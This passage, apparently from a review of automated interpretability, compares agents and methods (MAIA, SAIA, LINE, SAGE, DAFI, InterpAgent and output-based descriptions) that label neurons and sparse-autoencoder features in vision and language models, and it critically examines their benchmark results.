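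If a unit's top images all show corgis on a beach, it is hard to tell from the training images whether the unit responds to the breed or the background. Testing the unit on a generated image of a corgi in the snow can show which.

Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on these pictures and took the 50 most informative of the 512 units in its last layer. They asked MAIA whether each one responds to a single breed regardless of the background. The prompt listed the breeds and backgrounds but not which went together. MAIA judged that 22 units did, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those alone, still using the biased pictures.

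| Units used | Number | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 | 0.731 |
| Most informative | 50 | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 0.705 |
| Chosen by a standard statistical method | 22 | 0.757 |
| Chosen by MILAN's labels | 23 | 0.786 |
| Chosen by GPT-4V's labels for the top images | 23 | 0.690 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 0.837 |

The last two rows both used GPT-4V, which did worse than the average random choice with top images alone but did best with experiments. The same statistical method reached 0.865 with 22 units when it could use a small set of pictures without the bias. MAIA came fairly close without any such pictures.

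The comparison isn't quite even, because MAIA directly answered the question that mattered, while for the other two labelling methods the researchers took general-purpose labels and kept the units whose labels mentioned dogs and not backgrounds. Results from random choices of units also varied by about 0.05, as much as MAIA's lead over MILAN. The experiment used only one classifier and one dataset, so it can't show how reliable that lead is.

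### What happens without exemplars or without generated images

MAIA had both exemplars and generated images, so its lead over MILAN doesn't show that generated images are better evidence. To find out what each contributes, Rott Shaham and colleagues ran the agent on the expert-labelled units with exemplars alone and with generated images alone. Both versions still worked, but on average each did worse than the full agent.

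They also replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3. The paper's results table labels its settings only by image source, so it isn't clear whether the middle row below is for the full set of tools or for generated images alone. Each cell again gives the averages for the best-fitting and worst-fitting prompts.

| Source of images | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet exemplars | 3.53 / 1.54 | 1.48 / −0.37 | 2.34 / 1.90 |
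| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 3.62 / 1.75 |
| DALL-E 3 | 4.64 / 1.53 | 1.88 / −0.27 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

Giving the agent only exemplars hurt its labels more on some models than on others. On CLIP the labels hardly separated the two groups of prompts (2.34 against 1.90), while on ResNet-152 they did nearly as well as when the agent used Stable Diffusion. Using DALL-E 3 improved scores a lot on two models but not on DINO. Some of that gain may be an artifact, because DALL-E 3 also generated the test images. An agent that has experimented with DALL-E 3 has seen what it draws for a given phrase, which helps the agent choose phrases that score well.

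The general result agrees with *FIND*, where the GPT-4 agent did much better when it started from examples. It also agrees with De Schamphelaere and colleagues' work on language models, where labels written only from generated texts missed most of the activating excerpts.

Exemplars and written tests complement each other. Exemplars give an agent a starting point, and generated or edited images then narrow down what the unit responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest giving agents methods like MILAN as a tool for the first step, and MAIA often began by retrieving exemplars. When such an agent beats an exemplar method, the experiment has compared exemplars plus tests with exemplars alone.

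### An agent that checks its own conclusion

MAIA decides when to stop, and it sometimes stops too early, after a single generated image with a high activation. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that has to pass a check before it can stop. SAIA has tools much like MAIA's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model and a newer image generator, Flux.1-dev.

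SAIA explains a model's score for a whole category, such as "vase" or "teacher", rather than a unit in a middle layer. It aims to find out what else the score depends on, for instance whether a vase detector needs flowers in the vase. The procedure would be the same for a neuron, since the category score is also a single number for each image.

The agent first experiments until it reaches a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then writes two sets of prompts. Both sets mention the category, but only one mentions the attribute the agent named. If the average scores for the two resulting sets of images are far enough apart, the agent stops. If not, it gets the images and their scores back, looks for what it missed and begins another round. After ten rounds, it returns the conclusion that matched the scores best. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

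In one run, SAIA concluded that a model detects teddy bears better in educational settings. The check images did not support this, because the highest-scoring ones showed a child playing with the bear, whether or not the setting was a classroom. SAIA narrowed its next hypotheses accordingly.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with a known dependence. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for a second attribute, and reduces the object's score if the attribute is missing. For example, a bird detector might give full scores only to birds on a beach. The models cover 18 types of dependence, including color, material, background and the apparent gender of a person. Some are deliberately unnatural, such as a suit detector that favors women in suits, so that the agent can't succeed by guessing common biases.

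SAIA outperformed versions without the self-check, and its explanations generally predicted the models' scores better with each round. It also tested widely used models and reported that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, a detector trained for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

The check can still pass a wrong explanation, for the same reason that "clock times" passed its first tests. Suppose the teacher score depends on a blackboard. Nearly every generated classroom has one and few of the other images do, so "classroom" would separate the two sets very well. Only a classroom without a blackboard, or a blackboard in a field, would reveal the mistake, and the check includes neither.

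### A fixed loop instead of free choice

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes systems like MAIA, in which an agent chooses its own tools, as complex and hard to interpret. It replaces them with a loop that follows the same steps every time, using the small language model Llama 3.1 8B and Stable Diffusion XL.

The loop keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each unit. To fill it, the program measures the unit's activations on 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. It takes the five highest-scoring categories and five random ones, then scores these ten again on generated images. Each of ten rounds has four steps:

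1. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. Given "strawberry" and "cherry", for example, it might propose "red fruit".
2. The generator makes five pictures of the concept with varied angles and lighting.
3. The vision model processes the pictures.
4. The unit's average activation on the five pictures becomes the concept's score on the scoreboard.

At the end, the language model proposes a broader concept based on the three highest-scoring ones, and the program scores it in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label. The process tests 21 concepts per unit, using about 105 generated pictures. In one case, the initial label was "pool table", but the unit responded more strongly to "weightlifting", and the language model then proposed "physical exercise".

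The program starts from corpus evidence, as MAIA often does, but it passes only category names to the language model, not images. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that on average 25 percent of the final concepts were not in the starting vocabulary.

LINE was compared with three other methods, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD, on 100 units per model. INVERT extends Network Dissection with logical combinations of concepts. DnD has one model caption the active parts of the top images and another summarize the captions. The score, AUC, is the chance that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than a control picture does, so a useless label would score 0.5.

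| Model and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A bug in the original DnD code affects DnD's scores on the last two models. Even with DnD excluded, LINE clearly leads on all six models, with the largest leads on ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. The comparison doesn't include MAIA, so it can't show whether a fixed loop works better than letting the agent choose its own tests.

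The AUC also favors LINE because the loop searches for the phrase whose generated pictures activate the unit most, and the AUC is higher when a label's generated pictures activate the unit. A second measure, less closely tied to the search, correlates the unit's activations with a separate model's ratings of how well the label fits each image. With this model, SigLIP, LINE came first on four models, but DnD was better on the two trained on Places365 (0.064 against 0.051 and 0.057 against 0.036). No method scored above 0.081 on any model. SigLIP's ratings are probably a rough guide to what a unit responds to, but a correlation of 0.08 is a reason not to treat these units as explained, even when the AUC is 0.97.

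LINE also tends to choose narrow labels because it averages activations on positive tests only. Suppose a unit responds to all red fruit, with an activation of 9 for strawberries, 8 for cherries and 7 for raspberries. The concept "strawberry" scores 9, while "red fruit", tested with pictures of all three, scores about 8. The program returns "strawberry", although "red fruit" is the correct label. The summary step ensures that the broader concept is a candidate, but LINE still selects the label with the highest average activation. A person who reads the whole scoreboard can notice that three red fruits are at the top. The loop also has no boundary tests, so nothing lowers the score of a label that names the wrong property of the pictures.

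At 105 pictures per unit, an SAE with 100,000 features would need more than ten million generated pictures, and an agent that reasons about each experiment must also run a large language model. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, consider this kind of naming impractical for a full set of SAE features. Their system first selects the few dozen features a particular classification task needs, then has a MAIA-style agent name them. They still want a person to check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features, and to look for correctly named features that only reflect a coincidence in the training data.

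## Agents that test features in language models

An agent that studies a language model can write its own test sentences, so it doesn't need an image generator. It runs the model on a sentence to get an activation for every token, and it can change one word while leaving the rest intact. Neuronpedia already holds exemplars and labels for many SAE features, which gives the agent a starting point. Most of the agents described here start from corpus evidence and try to improve on it, so the useful comparison is between a feature's label before and after testing.

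### How SAGE tests its hypotheses

SAGE, an agent developed by Han and colleagues, starts with a feature's ten top-activating examples from Neuronpedia. GPT-5 performs every step, with separate prompts for proposing hypotheses, writing tests, interpreting the activations and reviewing the outcome. It first proposes four hypotheses. The prompt instructs it to make them specific enough to test ("English -tion suffixes" rather than "English words") and to include at least one that predicts what will leave the feature inactive.

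For each hypothesis, SAGE writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right. It then measures the activation and takes one of four steps, shown here with the invented timetable unit.

| Result | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong activation, as predicted | Accept | "Clock times" predicts activity on "The shop shuts at 5:30", and the activation is 8.3. |
| Partial match | Refine | "Expressions of time" fits "8:15" but not "noon", so SAGE narrows it to times in digits. |
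| The opposite of the prediction | Refute | "Train departures" gives 0.0 on a sentence about a train with no time in it. SAGE keeps the hypothesis and writes another text to find out why. |
| Repeated failure | Reject | More sentences about trains also give 0.0, and SAGE drops the hypothesis. |

SAGE then uses a review prompt to check whether each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests and whether any strongly activating token from the exemplars remains untested. It can add more test sentences of three to ten words, but must conclude after three reviews. The final explanation combines all the accepted hypotheses, so it can list several meanings for a polysemantic feature.

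The number of starting hypotheses seems to matter little. The paper lists four in its setup and ten as the default elsewhere, but increasing the number from 5 to 15 raised the simulation score only from 0.648 to 0.667.

The clearest correction is to the label of the "can't" feature from the first section, which is in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Neuronpedia's broader label was negative contractions with "n't". Every "can't" fits that label, so examples containing "can't" could not contradict it, but tests on other contractions did. According to SAGE's final explanation, the feature activates on "'t" directly after "can", regardless of the surrounding punctuation or line breaks. On a test set of ten different contractions, Neuronpedia's label would have a precision of 0.1, because only "can't" would activate the feature.

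In another case, the tests clarified the limits of an existing description without contradicting it. Neuronpedia had described a feature of Gemma 2 2B as detecting synchronization between threads of a program, especially locks. SAGE confirmed that the feature was active on locking code in Python, C++ and Java, then tried "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate it. Neuronpedia's description was already about code, but readers couldn't have been sure from it whether the feature also responded to door locks.

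Many of SAGE's explanations describe exact strings. SAGE found that a feature Neuronpedia linked to land-based habitats and animals responds to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. Another explanation covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". This explanation is precise, but it is close to a list of the words tested, and a reader would struggle to use it to predict the feature's activation on a new word.

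### Large gains on written text, small ones on the corpus

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with labels that GPT-5 wrote by Neuronpedia's method from the same exemplars. They took ten random features from each of four layers in three models, 120 features in all, and measured two things:

- For written text, a language model composed new sentences from the explanation alone. A sentence counted as a success if its activation exceeded half of the maximum among the top ten exemplars.
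- For corpus text, they computed a simulation score on new excerpts with high, medium and low activations.

The table averages the four layers of each model.

| Model | Written text, Neuronpedia | Written text, SAGE | Corpus text, Neuronpedia | Corpus text, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

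SAGE roughly doubled the success rate on written text. The largest gain was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where the rate rose from 0.12 to 0.67. On corpus text, the gains ranged from zero in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, where both methods scored 0.65, to 0.18 in another layer. The figures for single layers are rough because each covers only ten features, so one feature going from complete failure to complete success moves the average by 0.1.

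The two measures differ for the reason Huang and colleagues illustrated with the years 2000 and 2001. Every excerpt with "can't" also fits the broader label "n't contractions", so testing that label on corpus text that activates the feature hardly lowers its score. Sentences written from the label mostly contain "don't", "isn't" or "won't", and nearly all of them fail to activate the feature.

The written test also favors SAGE because it resembles the experiments SAGE used to choose its explanation. It uses only text that fits the explanation, so it can't detect an explanation that is too narrow.

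SAGE's labels help a lot with writing inputs that activate a feature. They help less with predicting where the feature is active in ordinary text, since the correlation was already 0.64 and SAGE raised it by an average of 0.07.

### DAFI and the missing boundary tests

Liu and colleagues' agent DAFI describes both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. On the input side, it differs from SAGE mainly by weighting boundary and positive tests equally. It has up to ten rounds to reach the 80 percent pass mark on both types of test. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the explanations and the tests.

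DAFI can start from Neuronpedia's exemplars or from single-token probes, the scans described earlier that put each vocabulary token into a short template. The table gives percentages for DAFI from each starting point and for SAGE, on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B.

| Explanation | Positive tests that activate the feature | Boundary tests that don't | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, final | 84.6 | 72.8 | 78.3 |
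| DAFI from exemplars, first draft | 83.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| DAFI from exemplars, final | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| DAFI from single-token probes, first draft | 68.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| DAFI from single-token probes, final | 84.8 | 92.6 | 88.5 |

DAFI's final explanations beat SAGE's by 13.1 points, mostly because of the boundary tests. More than a quarter of the sentences just outside a SAGE explanation still activated the feature. This is expected, because SAGE accepts a hypothesis after positive tests succeed. In the timetable example, it would accept "clock times" and might never test a Bible verse.

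But better testing can't explain all of DAFI's lead, because its first drafts from exemplars already scored 3.8 points above SAGE's finished explanations. The two did almost equally well on positive tests, so the advantage again came from the boundary tests. DAFI's prompt calls for explicit exclusions, which probably helps because exclusions can make boundary tests easier, as they did for the timetable unit.

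Revision added 9.3 points to the drafts from exemplars and 15.8 to those from single-token probes, so testing can largely make up for a poor first draft. Probes also sometimes find tokens that are missing from the exemplars. In an earlier trial, the token that most strongly activated one feature was "endforeach", which closes a loop in the programming language PHP and appeared in none of the feature's Neuronpedia examples.

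The final scores are also somewhat flattering, because DAFI keeps its best round and reports the scores by which it chose that round. Suppose an explanation's true success rate on positive tests is 0.7 and each round uses five new sentences. It gets at least four right, and so passes, with a probability of

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.53

If the agent runs three rounds with equally good explanations, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.47³, or about 0.90. Running new tests on the chosen explanation would remove this bias. The bias is probably small on average, since most explanations changed little. In a larger set of 250 features, the lower of the two fractions improved for 88 features, stayed the same for 161 and fell for one.

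DAFI scored 91.4 on one model and its SAEs, but it scored lower on another model. On 100 features of Qwen3-1.7B, its input score was 75.3, or 80.5 when it could consult notes on successful revisions from its work on Gemma. Without the notes, 54 percent of positive tests in layer 7 activated the feature, compared with 90 percent in layer 27.

### What more freedom costs

Liu and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, again using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model. It had the same nine-step pipeline and pass marks as DAFI, and was told to diagnose failures, make any adjustments necessary and keep a log. It could read and rerun any step, and had no fixed procedure for repairs.

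With no limit on tokens, Claude Code reached an input score of 94.0, succeeding on 97.6 percent of positive tests and 90.7 percent of boundary tests. It used an average of 13.3 million tokens per feature, about 17 times DAFI's 0.76 million, and 52.9 million on one feature. When the researchers stopped it from starting new rounds after it had used up DAFI's token budget, its score fell to 84.0. It still averaged 3.1 million tokens because it always completed the first round.

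These token counts include the work of describing outputs, which SAGE doesn't attempt. SAGE used 0.80 million tokens per feature. Claude Code was also tested on only 25 features, compared with 100 for DAFI, so the 2.6-point lead may well be chance. On this evidence, a general agent can match a specialized one at describing inputs when given many more attempts.

### Features that seem to detect reasoning

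Most of these corrections concern words and phrases. Abstract labels such as "reasoning" are harder to check because no single word determines whether a text fits the label.

Researchers often look for reasoning features by running a model on worked solutions and on ordinary text, then picking the features whose activations differ most. This is still corpus evidence, and it can't separate properties that always occur together. Worked solutions contain reasoning, but they also contain phrases like "wait", "therefore" and "First, I need to", so the chosen features may respond only to the phrases.

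*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests such features in two stages. Its main results cover the 100 features with the largest contrast in each of 14 combinations of model layer and reasoning dataset. The models are two sizes of Gemma 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both stages use a feature's highest activation at any token of a text.

The researchers began by inserting a feature's favorite tokens into ordinary text. They took 64-token passages and added three strongly activating tokens, or two pairs of neighboring tokens, or one sequence of three, sometimes with the words that usually come before them. If a feature responds to reasoning itself, a few stray words should have little effect. They measured the effect by Cohen's d:

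d = (mean activation with inserted tokens − mean activation without) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature's mean activation rises from 10 to 18 and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.8, which is conventionally considered a large effect. The table combines the results for all 1,400 candidates, using the insertion method that worked best for each.

| Effect of inserting tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
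|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible or not statistically significant | mostly below 0.2 | 26% |

The share of candidate features with at least a small effect ranged from 45 to 90 percent across the 14 combinations. Choosing the best of eight insertion methods raises these figures, and a feature with a small effect may also respond to other things, so the usual summary that most reasoning features are driven by tokens is a little too strong. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 percent of candidates showed large effects.

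The results for activation levels are also mixed. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with a few words inserted, and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted words accounted for nearly all of the difference in means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical feature in that layer, the inserted words accounted for less than half of the difference.

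The study also gives a mathematical reason to expect features that track stock phrases. In its simplified model, the internal state on reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue that always has the same direction, such as the trace of the word "wait". The other is variation spread over many directions, since people can word the same argument in countless ways. A sparsity penalty of weight λ turns each coordinate x of this state into

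sign(x) × max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

so every coordinate shrinks by λ/2 and the small ones become zero. Suppose the cue has length 1, the variation also has length 1 but is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps 0.8 of its length, and so 64 percent of its squared length. A typical coordinate of the variation is only 0.1, which is below the cutoff of 0.2. Nearly all of them become zero, and about 1 percent of the variation's squared length survives. The model leaves out how an SAE learns its directions, so it makes the explanation plausible without proving it.

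### Counterexamples written by a model

Token insertion left about a quarter of the candidates unexplained. The researchers took up to 20 of these from each combination, 248 in all, and had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute the idea that they detect reasoning.

In each round, Gemini wrote five candidates for each of two kinds of counterexample: texts with the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation reached half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict on the feature.

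It judged none of the 248 features to be genuine reasoning features, and it was highly confident about 236 of them.

Counterexamples helped explain one feature of Gemma 3 4B. The passages that activated it included a solution to a problem about sharing 17 pieces of candy between two children, with phrases such as "I need to consider". Instructions for a bookshelf, which included "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", also activated it strongly. A paraphrase of the candy solution with the same division but no first person ("17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind") barely activated it. Gemini's resulting explanation was that the feature responds to someone announcing their next steps, whatever the subject.

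The candy example is stronger than some other counterexamples because its arithmetic stays the same. One text that was supposed to contain no reasoning describes a person working out which car tire looks low, which is arguably reasoning. Some paraphrases lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. For a feature that activates on plans for answering a question about AI ethics, one paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection.

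The standard is also strict enough that it could reject a fairly good feature. Suppose a feature did track reasoning and gave the wrong response to only 10 percent of such texts. Ten rounds allow up to 50 texts of one kind, and the feature would have an 89 percent chance of failing on at least three of them. In practice, though, the search seldom took that many rounds. Of the 153 features with published run lengths, 75 percent were finished within two rounds. At a 10 percent error rate, a feature would fail on at least three of ten texts only 7 percent of the time, so most of these features must have failed on much more than 10 percent of the texts designed to mislead them.

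Running the same procedure on features with well-established labels would show how often it rejects a correct label. Even without that check, the result seriously weakens the case for calling a single SAE feature a reasoning feature because it separates two kinds of text. The result doesn't show that the models lack internal representations of reasoning, which could be spread over many features.

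### Agents that also look for the features

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) also select features by contrasting their activations, but their system, InterpAgent, screens the candidates before explaining them. A user asks in plain language for features related to, say, Spanish. One agent runs groups of prompts through the model and tests whether each feature activates more strongly on one group than on the others. A language model then reviews the evidence for each candidate and discards those that don't fit the request. A second agent can refine the explanations of the remaining features.

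The screening removed all but 69 of the 8,353 candidates that statistical tests returned in a search for features specific to five language families. For Semitic languages, six of 3,394 candidates survived. Thousands of features can differ reliably between two groups of texts without representing what distinguishes the groups, a weakness the reasoning study also found.

Some independent evidence suggests that the search finds the right units. The researchers applied it to neurons in a small transformer, most of whose connections have a weight of zero, trained on Python code. Other researchers had already traced by hand four neurons that help this model close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them, ranking one as the top neuron for double quotes and the other among the top neurons for single quotes. It missed the other two. One activates on both kinds of quotes, and the search detects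 only differences between groups. The other's role depends on a quantity that the search didn't measure.

The evidence for the refinement step is weaker. For each feature, a language model drafts an explanation from the top-activating examples, then revises it up to four times after testing it on sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that shouldn't. Seven measures rank the draft and the revisions, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of sentences. A revised explanation ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats the first draft.

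But up to four revisions compete with one draft. If all five explanations were equally good and their scores independent, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. The figures for Gemini and Claude are about that high, and the figure for GPT-4o mini is lower. If the revisions closely resemble each other, the chance rate falls toward 50 percent, because four near-copies act more like a single competitor. The true chance rate is probably between 50 and 80 percent, so these win rates don't establish whether refinement helped.

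One of the published cases suggests that the scores are also noisy. The first draft of the explanation for a Gemma 2 2B feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revisions added that the text is informal French, which the exemplars support. Two of these revisions are almost the same, both describing informal French syntax and phrases in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. In the activation test, one had a Cohen's d of 2.53 and ranked first, while the other had −0.72, meaning that the sentences expected to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. Because the explanations are so similar, most of that difference must come from the particular test sentences that the language model happened to write.

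## Testing what a unit does to the model's output

An agent can test any number of sentences and learn which ones activate a unit, but not how the unit affects the model's output. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, promotes "cute" and "lovely". The label "cat words" could pass every positive and boundary test, but someone who relied on it to make the model write about cats would get affectionate adjectives instead.

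The inputs that activate a unit can differ from the outputs it promotes because the two depend on different weights. An SAE computes a feature's activation by multiplying the layer's internal state by one list of numbers, the encoder direction. A second list, the decoder direction **d**, determines what amplifying the feature adds to that state. Training doesn't force the two directions to relate to the same tokens. A neuron likewise has separate incoming and outgoing weights. Some difference is expected because a language model predicts what comes next, and detecting one word often helps to predict another.

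Editing the input doesn't isolate the effect either, because changing "cat" to "dog" in a prompt also changes thousands of other activations.

### Reading the effect from weights or from a run

The cheapest way to find a unit's effect, vocabulary projection, needs no text at all. A language model's last step multiplies its final internal state by a matrix W, with one row per token, to give each token a logit. Logits are raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Vocabulary projection applies the same step to the unit's output direction:

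**w** = W · LayerNorm(**d**)

LayerNorm, the model's own rescaling, in its basic form subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The direction most promotes the tokens with the highest values in **w** and most suppresses those with the lowest.

Suppose an internal state had only three numbers and the cat feature's direction were **d** = (2, 0, −2). Its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.63, so LayerNorm turns it into (1.22, 0, −1.22).

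| Token | Row of W | Value in **w** |
|---|---|---|
| cute | (1, 0.5, −1) | 2.4 |
| lovely | (1, 0, −0.5) | 1.8 |
| cat | (0.2, 1, 0.2) | 0.0 |
| fierce | (−1, 0, 1) | −2.4 |

The projection suggests "affectionate words", although the feature activates on "cat".

Vocabulary projection ignores every layer between the unit and the output. Liu and colleagues note that the projected tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature in early layers, and are closer to the feature's real effect in late layers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show how early-layer projections can mislead. A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model activated on "primary" and projected to forms of the same word. Moderate amplification had no clear effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 projected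 to forms of "hair" without activating on those tokens. Amplifying it to the right degree produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

The token change method accounts for the effect of later layers on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues run the model on 32 random passages, first normally and then with the feature forced to a high value, and average the change in each token's logit. A language model then writes a description from the tokens whose logits changed most. They estimate that, compared with a corpus scan, describing every feature of one type in Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times less computation with vocabulary projection and about 390 times less with token change.

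Both methods look only at the next token. To see the effect on longer text, a researcher keeps the feature amplified while the model writes a passage. Too little amplification has no effect and too much makes the text incoherent, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose strengths that shift the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. At twice their usual upper limit, a feature for buying things made the model write little except "purchase purchase purchase".

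### Exemplar-based and output-based descriptions compared

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of thousands of units on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more on average. This test is easier to pass than one with boundary sentences. "Train departures" would probably pass for the timetable unit, because a few of the five sentences would contain a clock time.

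For the output test, the researchers apply the feature at four strengths, two positive and two negative, while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. They repeat this with two random features. A language model judge then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, first on inputs and then on outputs. The residual stream is the internal state that runs through the whole model, and an MLP is a block within a layer that adds to it.

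| Description based on | Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top exemplars | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
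| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Exemplar-based descriptions did better on inputs in all four columns. On outputs, the output-based methods led by 6 to 9 points for the Gemma residual features and the Llama neurons. On the Llama SAE, however, exemplars matched token change and clearly beat vocabulary projection, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues overstate the result when they say that output-based descriptions did better on outputs across all models and feature types.

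Combining the evidence helped more consistently. For the Gemma residual features, an explainer given all three kinds of evidence scored 10 points higher on inputs than one given only exemplars, and 8 points higher on outputs than one given only the vocabulary projection. Joining the three finished descriptions instead scored slightly higher on outputs but lost much of the gain on inputs.

Better exemplar labels improved output scores only slightly. Choi and colleagues' neuron labels, each the best of many candidates, scored 89.8 on inputs, four points above the ordinary exemplar labels. On outputs they scored 39.0, only two points above the ordinary labels and not far above chance.

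The output scores depend on the judge, and it isn't clear which model that was. The two versions of the paper report matching scores but name different judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. In the revised version, three graduate students did the judge's task for 100 features, and GPT-4o mini passed a statistical test for replacing human annotators. Six students also rated the descriptions directly. They preferred exemplars for inputs, vocabulary projection for outputs and the combination for both, though projection's advantage on outputs was smaller than in the judge's scores.

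### Inputs for features that seemed inactive

An output-based description can also suggest inputs that might activate a feature. Up to 29 percent of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs are "dead", meaning they never activated on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues created about 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 dead features. Some were sentences based on the output-based descriptions, but most were random combinations of the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses.

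These prompts activated 62 percent of the residual features but only 9 percent of the MLP features. A single token after the start-of-text marker was enough in 73 percent of the successes, while sentences written from the descriptions accounted for 12 percent. One revived feature had a projection full of words about games and players, and a line about choices and branching narratives in games activated it.

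The experiment lacks a control with tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Some of these features might have activated on almost any large set of unusual prompts, so the 62 percent doesn't measure how much the output evidence helped. The experiment does show that many features called dead can activate on inputs missing from the corpus.

### Revising an output description

DAFI, the agent that raised input scores through repeated testing, also revises its output descriptions. It amplifies the feature in text that already activates it, usually at the most active token, and records up to 30 tokens with the largest logit increases and 30 with the largest decreases. A language model judge marks the tokens that the description covers. The score is

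Output score = (increases on covered tokens − decreases on covered tokens) / all increases

Suppose that amplifying the cat feature raises "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. "Affectionate words" covers the first two, so it scores 7 / 8 = 0.88. "Adjectives for animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (7 − 2) / 8 = 0.63. The subtraction penalizes descriptions that are too broad.

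On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI averaged 66.7 percent and token change averaged 27.8 percent. The gap was widest in the first layer (63.7 percent against 10.8 percent) and narrowest in layer 24 (73.3 percent against 46.1 percent).

Most of this lead comes from revising descriptions against the same score that the comparison uses. In the full set of 250 features, DAFI's first drafts averaged 32.5, not far above the token-change baseline, and its final descriptions averaged 69.5. The agent may also respond to a low score by replacing the steering prompts or widening the set of tokens it considers. A score can then rise because the evidence changed, as with the rewritten boundary tests for "clock times". Context may also affect the comparison, since token change amplifies the feature in random text. Scoring both descriptions on new prompts would be fairer. DAFI also used about 157 times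 as many language-model tokens per feature, although that includes its work on inputs.

DAFI's third description, the functional one, states how the inputs that activate a unit relate to its effect on the model's output, for instance that mentions of cats make affectionate words more likely. A judge rates this description from 1 (no supported relation) to 5 (strongly supported). The average rating rose from 3.0 for first drafts to 4.0, the pass mark.

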